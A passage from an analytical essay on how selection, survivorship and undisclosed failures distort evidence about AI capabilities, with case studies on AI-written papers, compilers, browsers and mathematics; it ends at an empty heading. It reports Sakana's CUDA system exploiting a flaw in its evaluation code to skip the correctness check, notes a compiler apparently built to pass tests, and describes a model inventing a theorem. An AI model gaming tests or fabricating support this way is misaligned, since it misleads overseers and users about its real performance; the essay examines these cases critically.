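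The agents that revised their trust ended up with hardly more accurate beliefs about the claim than those that didn't. None of them coped with sources that were usually wrong. An agent that starts out trusting such a source accepts its first few reports, then finds that later ones agree with what it now believes. Ten yeses fit equally well with a true claim and an accurate source or with a false claim and a source that is always wrong. More yeses can't separate these two possibilities, so which one the agent believes depends on its starting opinion.

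Merdes and colleagues also told the agents how often claims of this kind were true. This helped the agents that used Olsson's formula estimate how accurate their sources were, especially when nearly all or nearly none of the claims were true. But their beliefs about the claims improved less than one might expect. In those extreme cases, they relied so heavily on this information that they almost ignored the reports, even from good sources.

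Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves the bootstrapping problem, because neither accurately estimates a source's reliability when no record of checked answers exists. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, likewise identify conditions in which no strategy for judging the quality of evidence helps. The alternative is to compare a source's past reports with known outcomes, as can be done with a pregnancy test, since it eventually becomes clear who was pregnant. A chatbot user can still use the formulas to combine an answer with what she already believes. But if she has never checked any of the chatbot's answers, her trust in it depends mainly on the values of r and a that she happened to start with.

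### The best of fifty attempts

These models also assume that the user sees whatever the source produces, which isn't so when a developer posts the best of fifty browser games. To work out how much this weakens the evidence, suppose the AI model succeeds at a share p of its attempts, and that the attempts are independent. It fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that the developer has at least one success to show after n attempts is:

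1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Compare a model that succeeds 90% of the time with one that succeeds 5% of the time. If the developer made a single attempt and would have posted the result whatever it was, the probability of seeing a working game is 0.9 with the better model and 0.05 with the worse one. The likelihood ratio is 18, which is strong evidence that the developer used the better model. If the developer made fifty attempts and posted a success, the better model was practically certain to succeed at least once, but the worse model also had a 92% chance of doing so. The ratio is then only about 1.08, which is very weak evidence. The last column below shows what a viewer should conclude if she initially thought the two success rates equally likely.

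| Attempts made | Chance of a success at a 90% rate | Chance of a success at a 5% rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the 90% rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 18 | 95% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 23% | 4.4 | 82% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 40% | 2.5 | 71% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 64% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 92% | 1.08 | 52% |

Viewers rarely know how many attempts there were, and even a suspicion of selection greatly weakens the evidence. If a viewer thinks the developer is equally likely to have made one attempt or fifty, the likelihood ratio falls from 18 to just under 2. If she thinks there is only a 10% chance of fifty attempts, it still falls to about 6.6.

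A success picked from many attempts still makes very low success rates unlikely. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has only about a 5% chance of producing a working game in fifty attempts, so a working game favours a model with a 5% success rate over this one by about 19 to 1. If we know that a developer made fifty attempts and the best game still doesn't work, the model is almost certainly bad at making games.

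The calculation assumes that the developer can tell good games from bad ones. The better they are at this, the less we learn about the AI model from seeing a good game. If they can't do it at all and post one of the fifty at random, the game will work 90% of the time for the better model and 5% for the worse one, as it would with a single attempt, so the likelihood ratio is 18 again. Suppose instead that they recognise every good game but also mistake one bad game in ten for a good one, and post a random game from the ones they think are good. With plenty of attempts, the posted game will work about 99% of the time for the better model and 34% for the worse one, a ratio of about 2.9.

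The person who selects the output is also part of the source. If 5% of a model's games work, the model and someone who can spot a working game will together produce at least one from 92% of batches of fifty. Customers who have the same help may be happy with the model. But if a model's legal advice is good 5% of the time, a customer who can't tell good advice from bad will be right to trust it only 5% of the time.

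### The planes that did not come back

Selection can happen without anyone hiding failures. During the Second World War, the mathematician Abraham Wald studied how well aircraft survived enemy fire at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group. In the popular story, the military wanted to add armour where returning planes had the most bullet holes, but Wald told them to armour the places with the fewest, because planes hit there had not come back. The mistake he is said to have corrected is called survivorship bias.

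Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* reports very little evidence for the best parts of this story. Wald's memoranda are severely technical and contain no recommendations to the military. The familiar picture of a plane covered in red dots isn't his. *That Survivorship Bias Plane* (Liu, 2025) traces it to Cameron Moll, who made it around 2005 and used it in talks to web designers. But the reasoning in the story is sound, and the story has some support. W. Allen Wallis, who worked with Wald, later recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts that showed the most hits on returning planes. Wald assumed that enemy fire hit all parts of the planes evenly. If so, the parts with unusually few holes on returning planes are those where a hit was most likely to bring a plane down.

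*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), a posthumous reprint of the memoranda, includes an example in which 400 planes go out and 380 return. Of the 380, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. These planes survived all 102 hits they took, so someone who looked only at them might think that hits were harmless.

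To estimate the real danger, Wald assumed that enemy fire had brought down all 20 missing planes, and that a plane had the same chance, q, of surviving each hit. He then imagined that the enemy had fired dummy bullets. If a share q of the planes with one hit survive, the 32 that came back with one hit represent 32/q planes that would have done so had the bullets been harmless. The 20 with two hits represent 20/q² planes, and so on. With dummy bullets all 400 planes would have returned, 320 of them still without a hit, so the others must add up to 80:

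32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

The solution is q of about 0.85, so each hit had about a 15% chance of bringing down a plane. Later in the work, Wald dropped the assumption that every hit was equally dangerous and calculated limits on the answer instead. Analysts then used his method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

Wald could estimate what had happened to the missing planes because he knew that 400 had gone out. If he had known only about the 380 that returned, he would have had no total to put on the right-hand side of his equation, and any value of q would have been possible.

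People who see AI output online are usually in that position. Suppose a thousand people each ask a chatbot for a short story, and only a few who get a good one post it. Each of them made one attempt and described it honestly, but readers see the best of a thousand. The flaws that remain can also mislead. If the AI-written programs in use have many ugly menus but hardly ever crash, that may be because people threw away the ones that crashed.

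### When silence is bad news

A viewer who doesn't know how many attempts a developer made can ask. If the developer won't answer, an economic argument that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981 favors assuming the worst.

Suppose a developer has measured its model's success rate, and customers think the rate is equally likely to be 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The developer can publish the figure or say nothing, but it can't lie. If customers took silence to mean an average rate of 50%, a developer with a rate of 70% or 90% would do better to publish. Only developers with rates of 10%, 30% or 50% would then stay silent, so customers would lower their estimate for silent developers to 30%. A developer with a rate of 50% would then want to publish too. The estimate would fall to 20%, and a developer with a rate of 30% would publish. In the end only a developer with a rate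 of 10% would stay silent, and customers would be right to take silence to mean that rate. Economists call this unravelling.

The argument depends on customers knowing that the developer has a figure to publish. Suppose they think there is an even chance that the developer never measured its success rate, and they would expect a rate of 50% if it hadn't. Developers with rates of 50% or more will still publish. But a developer with a rate of 10% or 30% does better by staying silent, because customers can't tell it from one that has no figure, and their best estimate for a silent developer is about 41%.

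Unravelling can also stop early if publishing is expensive, or if customers don't think about why a developer is silent. For the number of attempts, the biggest obstacle to unravelling is usually that customers can't verify what the developer tells them. A developer whose model wrote a good game on the first try has a strong reason to say so, because the claim, if believed, raises the likelihood ratio from near 1 to 18. But a developer who needed fifty tries can make the same claim about an equally good game, so the claim is weak evidence if nobody can check it.

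### Selected evidence that helps

Limited time can prevent unravelling too, because an evaluator may be unable to look at everything even if the developer offers it. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) models selection in such cases. A researcher privately collects a number of results and shows the evaluator only the highest ones. The evaluator knows how many results were collected and allows for the selection. In this model, she sometimes makes better decisions than she would if shown the same number of results chosen at random.

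Suppose each result is a product's true quality plus some luck, and the evaluator sees one result. If luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten results will average about 1.54 above the true quality. But the best of ten varies less than a single random result, with a standard deviation of about 0.59. An evaluator who knows she is seeing the best of ten can subtract 1.54 and get a more precise estimate than a random result would have given her.

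The effect is reversed if luck follows the exponential distribution, in which very large values are more common. The best of ten then has a standard deviation of about 1.24 and is a worse guide than a random result. The Gumbel distribution lies between these two cases. With it, selection raises the result by a fixed amount that the evaluator can subtract, so she neither gains nor loses. In general, for a single result, more selection always helps if log(−log F(x)) is concave and always hurts if it is convex, where F(x) is the probability that luck is no greater than x.

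This result doesn't make the browser game good evidence, because the game either works or doesn't. After fifty attempts, both the good and the bad model have almost certainly produced one that works, so their best games look the same. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) studies a case in which luck takes only two values and finds that the evaluator loses from selective reporting if accepting a treatment is costly enough. Selection is more useful when quality has no obvious limit. An examiner who lets a student choose her best topic out of ten can learn a lot from the answer, because a student who is weak on her best topic is probably weak on all of them.

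The examiner needs to know that there were ten topics. A 2018 draft of *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio et al.) shows that an evaluator tends to be worse off when she is unsure how many results there were. But if luck is normally distributed and there is an even chance of one result or two, she often still does better with a selected result than with a random one. Even an evaluator who doesn't suspect selection can gain from it if she starts out strongly inclined to reject. Selection leads her to accept more products, and the good ones she would otherwise have rejected can outweigh the extra bad ones.

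The evaluators discussed so far all reason as the theory says they should, except the one who suspects nothing. *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection* tested the theory with people playing both researcher and evaluator. The researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly. In theory, a researcher can lose from being able to select results, because the evaluator allows for the selection, but the researchers in the experiment always gained from it.

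## What showcase artifacts have shown

In September 2020 the Guardian ran an opinion piece by GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" In an accompanying note, the editors said that GPT-3 had written eight essays and that they had combined the best parts of each, cutting and rearranging as they would for a human contributor. They said they could have printed one of the eight whole, but readers who saw only the combined version couldn't judge that. The piece proved that GPT-3 could write some good paragraphs, but not that it could write a good essay, since the editors had chosen and ordered the paragraphs.

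Developers now showcase much larger pieces of work, and some disclose far more about failed attempts and human help. Outsiders can also check more in a research paper or computer program than in an essay.

### A paper that passed peer review

The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with university researchers, uses existing language models to do machine-learning research. Given a broad topic, it proposes ideas, searches the literature, writes and runs code for experiments, and writes a paper about the results. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Nature, 2026), Lu, Lu and colleagues describe submitting three of the system's papers, with the organisers' agreement, to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which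 ones.

One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, averaging 6.33, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The other two fell below it. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The team had decided beforehand to withdraw any paper that succeeded, so the organisers never made a final decision on this one. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the organisers could in theory have rejected it, but they later told the team they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

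The successful paper reports an idea that failed, which suited a workshop about disappointing results. The system had tried to make neural networks better at combining familiar parts in new ways by penalising a network during training if its internal representation changed a lot from one step of the input to the next. The penalty didn't help on artificial arithmetic problems.

The team then went through the paper and its code. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), an earlier technical report on the project, describes an overlap of about 57% between the training and test problems, so a network could have done well on much of the test by remembering answers. The team also found a caption that misdescribed its graph and a figure that contradicted the text. The paper was unclear about which part of the network the penalty applied to, and the team worried that readers would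 assume the wrong one.

The team had permission to publish two of the three reviews. Neither mentions the overlap, and one describes the penalty as applying to the wrong part of the network. The reviewers can't be faulted much for this, since they were judging a short paper and not auditing its code. But their approval shows only that they found the paper interesting and plausible, which it could be even if its experiments were unsound.

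### What the filtering leaves intact

People chose among the system's outputs at every stage before any reviewer saw a paper. For the paper that passed, they picked one of 25 ideas, then one of eight attempts at the experiments, then one of 24 write-ups. The two unsuccessful papers were picked from seven and six write-ups. The paper that passed had the most write-ups to choose from, but three papers are too few to conclude much from that.

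The team's descriptions of this process don't entirely match. Yamada and colleagues mention about forty ideas, whereas the later count is 161, mostly because it lists 136 ideas for the third paper instead of about twenty. The selection criteria also differ. Lu and colleagues list whether an idea fitted the workshop, whether the code ran and did what the idea required, and whether the formatting was correct. Sakana AI said in 2025 that the team had submitted what it thought were the top three papers, allowing for diversity, and Yamada and colleagues say they chose each manuscript for its coherence and scientific quality. The criteria matter because removing only papers with broken formatting changes the odds of acceptance less than having an expert look for the best science.

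Lu and colleagues defend the filtering by pointing out that without it the same papers would still have existed in their final form, alongside more papers and at a greater total cost. This is a good defence of the existence claim, that the system produced at least one paper that scored well enough to pass. Nobody edited the text, the code or the figures, so the team avoided the problem with the Guardian's essay.

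A reliability claim has to cover all 37 write-ups, not only the three that the team submitted, one of which passed review. If none of the other 34 could have passed, a write-up picked at random would have had a one in 37 chance of being good enough. If the other 34 were as good as the three submissions, the chance would have been closer to one in three. Nobody sent the other 34 to reviewers, so we don't know which figure is nearer the truth.

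Even for the filtered papers, one success in three gives little information about the pass rate. If each submission had a 70% chance of passing, like an ordinary submission to this workshop, exactly one of three would pass about 19% of the time (3 × 0.7 × 0.3²). If each had a 10% chance, exactly one would pass about 24% of the time (3 × 0.1 × 0.9²). The likelihood ratio of the 70% rate to the 10% rate is about 0.8, so the result only slightly favours the lower rate. It is strong evidence against a rate as low as one in a thousand.

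The team mostly claimed only what it could support. Yamada and colleagues write that they wanted to find out whether the system could produce at least one paper that survives review, not how often it could. Lu and colleagues accept that it can't consistently meet even a workshop's standard. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, the information scientist Jodi Schneider agrees that a mediocre graduate student could get one out of three papers into a venue that accepts 70% of submissions. Jeff Clune, one of the project's leaders, calls the papers "okay but not great".

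Clune also estimates that the system produced a passable paper for around $140, within 15 hours. That seems to be the price of a single run. A laboratory that wanted passable papers would also have to pay for discarded runs and for people to find the good papers. At least three of the project's researchers read many of the system's papers to select the submissions, and also checked the code. The submissions therefore depended on the researchers as well as the system, and a buyer without their expertise would probably get worse results.

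### An AI judge for AI papers

Three papers are too few to show whether the system is improving, and human reviewers don't have time for hundreds. So the team built the Automated Reviewer, which uses OpenAI's o4-mini model to write five reviews of a paper and combine them into a decision. They used it to score papers that The AI Scientist wrote with models released between 2023 and 2025, and those from newer models scored higher. In its 2026 announcement of the Nature paper, Sakana AI called this "a clear scaling law" and said the Reviewer matches human performance.

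To test the Reviewer, the team compared its decisions with ICLR's own decisions on human-written papers. The human figures come from another conference, NeurIPS, which sent about a tenth of its 2021 submissions to two separate committees. The team treated one committee's decision as correct and counted how often the other disagreed. "Wrongly" in the table below therefore means only that a judge disagreed with a human decision. The last two columns give each verdict's likelihood ratio for the claim that the paper deserved acceptance.

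| Judge | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects | Balanced accuracy | Ratio of an "accept" | Ratio of a "reject" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | 52% | 17% | 66% | 1.6 | 0.35 |
| Human committee, 2021 papers | 17% | 52% | 66% | 2.8 | 0.63 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good papers that a judge accepts and the share of bad papers that it rejects. The human committee was strict and the Reviewer is lenient, but their balanced accuracy is the same because each one's rate of accepting bad papers equals the other's rate of rejecting good ones. If 32 of 100 papers deserve acceptance, the Reviewer will accept about 27 of them along with 35 of the other 68, so fewer than half of its acceptances will be right. The human committee would accept about 15 good papers and 12 bad ones. The committee's acceptances are therefore better evidence than the Reviewer's,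 but its rejections are weaker evidence.

Part of this comes from the acceptance threshold the team chose. In another test, they used a version that wrote only one review and told it to reject papers when uncertain. It wrongly accepted 18% and wrongly rejected 41%, which gives an "accept" a ratio of about 3.3. The team saw no meaningful improvement in this and kept the lenient version. That may be reasonable for ranking papers, but a lenient reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a particular paper is good.

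Sakana also pointed out that the Reviewer had a higher F1 score than the human committee, with 0.67 on the 2025 papers against the humans' 0.49 on a different set. F1 combines the share of good papers a judge accepts with the share of its acceptances that are right. But F1 rises with the proportion of good papers in the sample, and the 2025 sample had a much higher proportion. A judge that accepted every paper in it would have scored about 0.61. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of papers differ and the comparison is not exact, though they know of no better one.

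A judge that is often wrong about single papers can still detect a trend, because random errors average out over many papers. Errors that depend on which model wrote the paper are more likely to distort the trend. Newer models write more fluently, and a judge that mistakes fluency for good science would give their papers higher scores even if the experiments were no better. The Reviewer sees only the finished paper, so it would probably have missed the overlap that the team found in the code. AI judges may also favour writing by models like themselves. The comparison with ICLR's decisions couldn't have revealed any of these problems, because it used papers written by people.

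Three workshop submissions provide a little evidence about how the Reviewer handles AI papers. With its usual instructions, it rated all three below the standard of a top conference, and the team's own researchers agreed. After the team adjusted the instructions for a workshop, the Reviewer approved only the paper that the human reviewers had liked. This is encouraging, but picking one of the three at random would have had a one in three chance of giving the same result.

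The samples behind the trend are also small. Most models contributed either three or six papers, based on three ideas. A related test found that papers scored higher when the system could run more experiments, but each average came from just six papers, reviewed five times each. Those thirty scores measure the Reviewer's consistency better than they measure variation among papers. Newer models very likely do write better papers, and the scores fit that expectation, but they would also fit papers that had only become more convincing.

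### A compiler and its tests

In February 2026 the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described a project that outsiders could test much more thoroughly. He had sixteen copies of the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model work together on a C compiler, a program that translates code in the language C into processor instructions. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The project produced 100,000 lines of code.

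The compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system for three processor families. It could also build well-known programs, such as the database SQLite and a version of the video game Doom that ran. It passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard test suites Carlini tried. These results are strong evidence that the AI system produced a working compiler, because a compiler that only looked right could not build a version of Linux that starts.

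Carlini also lists many limits. Claude couldn't get the compiler to produce small enough code for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, so the compiler hands that stage to GCC, an established compiler written by people. The tools that turn its output into a finished program were still faulty, and he used GCC's versions in his demonstration. Some projects didn't compile. Even at its best, the compiler produced slower programs than GCC with all optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults and largely failed, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

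He left the programming to the agents and spent most of his effort on the tests and feedback that guided them. He collected test suites, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. When all sixteen agents got stuck on the same bug in Linux, he wrote a tool that compiled most of Linux with GCC and only a random selection of files with Claude's compiler. If the result failed, the problem was in one of those files, so each agent could work on a different bug. The finished compiler is therefore evidence about what Claude can do with an expert's tests and a correct compiler for comparison. Someone who wants a new kind of program usually has no correct version to compare it with.

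The 99% pass rate is in a sense a reliability claim, but about the compiler rather than Claude. The compiler could handle 99% of C programs correctly even if Claude failed at nine out of ten projects of this size. The rate for C programs in general may also differ from 99%. The agents repeatedly ran tests and fixed what failed, so the pass rate would have ended up high whether they were building a good general compiler or fixing one test case after another. Testing the compiler on programs that played no part in the work would give a better estimate.

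Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM and Clang tools that many programmers use to compile C, read the compiler's code and history and reviewed it in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He was impressed, and compared the compiler to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. But several design choices seemed to him meant to pass tests instead of solving the general problem. He expected the compiler to do poorly on code unlike its tests, and thought the public list of bugs supported this.

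Lattner also saw nothing new in the design. He thinks Claude learned from the code of GCC and LLVM during training and in effect translated large parts of it into another language. He doesn't hold this against the project, since he learned from GCC himself when he built Clang. But people have written many C compilers, published the code and taught the subject for decades, so success at this task is weaker evidence that Claude could write an equally large program that nobody has written before.

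Lattner could judge all this because Anthropic published the code's complete history as well as the finished product. The history shows when the agents added each part and what they later repaired. Carlini doesn't say whether he abandoned any earlier attempts with the same model, and the history doesn't show this either.

### When the test is wrong

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to rewrite small programs for Nvidia's graphics chips so that they would run faster. Sakana reported that the new versions were often 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard ones. Programmers outside the company tried the published code and found that one of the most impressive examples was slower than the original. Sakana then admitted that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let its programs avoid the check for correct answers,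 and withdrew the reported speedups.

A search of this kind tries many programs and keeps the fastest. Suppose that one program in a thousand exploits a flaw in the test and appears 100 times as fast, while real improvements are rarely more than twice as fast. After ten thousand attempts, about ten programs will exploit the flaw, and they will rank at the top. The more programs the system tries, the more likely it is that the best result is a mistake. This can happen without any intent to cheat. In such a case, an extraordinary score is a reason to check the test for flaws before accepting the result.

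### A browser that "kind of works"

Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools, offered hardly any test results for its own showcase. In January 2026 its chief executive, Michael Truell, announced that a swarm of AI agents had built a web browser in a week without human intervention. He wrote that the browser "kind of works", and Goldman (2026) reports in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that his post drew more than six million views. Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, says in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents wrote over a million lines of code while building the browser from scratch. He offers a screenshot and a link to the code, but no figures for how many web pages the browser could display.

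A sceptical programmer soon looked at the code. According to emsh.cat's *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), the project's automated checks were failing, the agents' recent changes had all been merged anyway, and people who tried to build the browser reported dozens of errors. The author thought anyone claiming to have built a browser should at least show that it compiles and can load a simple page.

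Cursor later added the browser's missing build instructions. Willison then compiled the browser and got a working window, as he describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, which has the same title as Lin's post. A week after the announcement, Willison interviewed Lin in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), and Lin showed the browser loading Wikipedia, CNN and a GitHub page, slowly but usably. Lin explained that the agents were free to introduce small errors because requiring every change to compile would have made thousands of agents wait for each other. Other agents usually fixed the errors a few changes later.

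If Lin is right, the critic and the company could both have been telling the truth, because a project like this can fail to compile on one day and work on another. But users need a working version, and Cursor announced the browser before giving outsiders an easy way to get one.

The interview also weakened the claim that the agents had started from scratch. They had used an existing library to arrange parts of the page and another to run JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. One agent had switched JavaScript off while others worked on their own version. Lin said he had never told the agents how much to write themselves. The claim is more accurate about human help. Lin could stop a run but not steer it, so nobody corrected the agents during a run, although he had spent a long time working out how to instruct and organise them.

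The critic then built a browser too. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how one person directing one agent for three days produced 20,000 lines of code that could display web pages, without the outside code libraries that Cursor's agents had used. Cursor's browser had about 1.6 million lines. This supports the claim that AI agents can build a simple browser, but it weakens the case for the swarm. Lin had wanted to know whether adding more agents lets a project go further, and he found Cursor's browser encouraging, but he needed to know what a single agent could do before he could tell. The two browsers aren't exactly comparable, since a person guided the work on the smaller one and nobody ran the same tests on both.

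### Products that help to build themselves

Cursor makes a related claim about its main product. *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) covers a talk in which the company's chief operating officer again used the browser as an example. Buntz responds "Kind of" to the claim that agents had built the browser from nothing.

Lin's post has better examples. In one, agents spent over three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one programming framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed the company's automated checks, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review. In another, an agent sped up a video-production feature 25-fold, and the company had already accepted the code for an upcoming product.

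The second example is better evidence, although the task was smaller. When a company puts code into a product, its customers will run into any mistakes, so the company has a reason to check the code first. It risks much less when it describes an experiment in a blog post. But the decision to accept the code is evidence about the company's reviewers as well as its agent, and Lin doesn't say how many other changes the reviewers turned down.

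OpenAI went further in February 2026, when it introduced GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". The company said its staff had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its release and interpret test results. This is an ordinary process, much like engineers using computers to design new computers, although the phrase suggests something circular if taken literally.

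When a model is said to have helped build itself, customers can test the new version but can't tell how much earlier versions contributed. The new version might be excellent because the old one found important bugs, or because the staff noticed which of its suggestions were wrong. The word "instrumental" fits both explanations. To distinguish them, OpenAI would have to compare similar work done with and without the model, or at least report how often its staff had to reject or redo the model's output.

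A statement that AI wrote 90% of a product's code has the same weakness, because it counts only the lines that passed review. If people kept asking until they got what they wanted, a model that wrote nine usable lines for every ten it proposed could lead to the same figure as one that wrote nine for every thousand, though the two would be very different to work with.

### What a case report can establish

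Reports on AI showcases are useful in much the same way as a medical case report on one patient, which can prove that a drug sometimes causes a rash but not how often. Carlini writes that he hadn't expected a result like his compiler to be possible so early in 2026. That one example was enough to disprove the belief that language models couldn't produce a program of that size.

Case reports are also useful for showing how things go wrong. One program that avoided its correctness check was enough to reveal the flaw in Sakana's evaluation, and Sakana could look for the same flaw elsewhere without knowing how common it was. Serious faults in a selected example are particularly informative. Experts had picked one paper from 24 versions and checked its code, but its training and test data still overlapped, so there is little reason to expect the versions they rejected to be sounder.

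We can learn more from a series of cases than from one, if someone sets the same task each time and reports the failures. Carlini had tried the compiler project with each model in the Claude 4 series. The early Opus models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. This is fair evidence of progress, though some of the improvement may have come from better tests and from having agents work in teams. It still doesn't show how often Opus 4.6 would succeed if it repeated the project, or how it would do on a different one.

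The failures in these reports can also become outdated, while the successes remain proof of what a model has done. The limits that Carlini found when a model built a compiler applied to that model in one set-up, and a newer model may not share them. The AI Scientist's workshop papers also came from models that are now well over a year old, so its one-in-three result is a poor guide to how a current system would do at the same workshop. That result was never a good estimate of the old system's success rate, so it isn't a firm baseline for measuring improvement either.

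## What changes when every attempt is counted

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, presents ten new results, including solutions to three problems from a well-known list by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* pointed out that the company gave a computing cost of about $2,000 but didn't mention failed attempts or problems that the model tried and couldn't solve. The ten results prove that the model can do original mathematics, but a mathematician considering giving it her own problem would also want to know how often it fails.

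The mathematician Terence Tao made a similar complaint about AI mathematics in general in a 2026 lecture. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) summarises it by calling announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Several groups, in mathematics and elsewhere, have published both the number of successes and the number of attempts.

### Seven hundred open problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, runs a website that lists more than 1,100 of Erdős's problems. In December 2025 a team at Google DeepMind gave Aletheia, a research agent built on the company's Gemini model, all 700 problems that the site then marked as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how many answers passed each stage of checking. Aletheia's own verifier, also an AI, filtered the answers first. Mathematicians then graded the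 answers it passed, except 12 that were too ambiguous to grade.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage | Share of all 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | | 100% |
| Answers that Aletheia's verifier passed | 212 | 30% | 30% |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 | 94% | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 32% | 9% |
| Answered the intended question | 13 | 21% | 1.9% |
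| Apparently new | 5 | 38% | 0.7% |

DeepMind could have published only the best of these, a solution to problem 1051. The team tentatively describes it as an early case of an AI solving a slightly non-trivial open problem of mild wider interest, and it led to a research paper written with human mathematicians. That announcement would have been true, but readers wouldn't have learned that about two-thirds of the gradable answers Aletheia had approved were wrong, or that experts had to read them to find the good ones.

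Fifty of the 63 correct answers solved a problem that Erdős hadn't meant to pose. In some cases the website or Erdős had stated the problem wrongly, which often made it trivial. More often Aletheia chose the wrong meaning of a technical term, because nobody had given it the definitions on Bloom's site. The low rate is therefore partly due to the test, and the same model might have done better with those definitions in its instructions.

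The last stage took the experts longest, because they had to search the literature for earlier solutions. At one point the team thought nine solutions were new. If it had announced them then, it would have claimed almost twice as many as the five that remained. The team warns that people may still find earlier versions of those five. Its experts thought none of the five would merit a research paper on its own.

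*From Solvers to Research* (2026) argues against calling 13 out of 700 the system's success rate, because the 13 include problems that Aletheia only found already solved in the literature, and nobody had confirmed that all 700 were really open. The count also leaves out any correct solutions among the 488 answers that the verifier rejected, because the mathematicians didn't grade them. A user who relied on the verifier wouldn't have seen those solutions either.

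### Problems with hidden answers

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians tried to avoid the trouble with old solutions by posing ten questions from their own unpublished work. They had already proved the answers and, according to *First Proof* (2026), posted them online in encrypted form. Anyone could try the questions for a week.

OpenAI published answers to all ten problems. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it describes at least five as very likely correct and withdraws its claim about another that it first thought was right. Staff sometimes suggested strategies for the model to retry, and for some problems they published the best of a few attempts. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reports that Google's agent seemed to solve six, one of them disputed, and that the two companies together may have solved eight. In the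 organisers' own tests, the best public models solved two. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Howlett that the models also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

This count covered every problem but not every attempt, and outsiders couldn't tell how much people had helped. So the organisers ran the next round themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They gave ten new problems to four AI systems, allowed no human help, and had thirty experts grade the 39 answers without knowing which system had written each one.

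The most impressive answer concerned an equation for heat flow with random noise. The mathematicians who posed the problem had needed four to five weeks to solve it. ProofCouncil, a program by academics in Zurich and Aarhus that makes repeated calls to commercial models, proved the result by a different route, and all three referees called the proof essentially flawless. The referees rejected the other three systems' answers to the same problem, so anyone shown only ProofCouncil's proof would think too highly of AI mathematics. One of the rejected answers, from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model that ProofCouncil mainly relied on, was presented as a complete proof but contained an error that a non-expert would have struggled to find.

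Between them, the four systems solved seven of the ten problems, but that figure counts the best of up to four answers to each problem. Of the 39 answers, 17 (44%) passed. ProofCouncil passed on six problems, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a program from the University of California, Los Angeles on five each, and a program from Princeton on one. Failed answers could look convincing. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's author and deduced the answer from it in a few steps. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement ChatGPT had to prove.

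In a third round in October, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and a system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none (First Proof, 2026). The headline result was again that at least one system had solved each problem, which is little help in judging any one system. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) allowed each system one attempt per question, so these scores include no retries. They are also much better than the June scores, although the new problems could have been easier or harder.

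The organisers say that OpenAI's model and ProofCouncil each solved two more problems than in June. This seems to credit ProofCouncil with seven in June, although only six of its answers passed. Server errors had stopped it from answering one problem, which the organisers thought it would plausibly have solved. Its June score is therefore seven out of ten if that problem is credited, six out of nine if it is left out, or six out of ten if it counts as a failure. Someone judging ProofCouncil's mathematical ability might reasonably leave the problem out, but a user who needed an answer that day would count it as a failure.

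### What a solved problem costs

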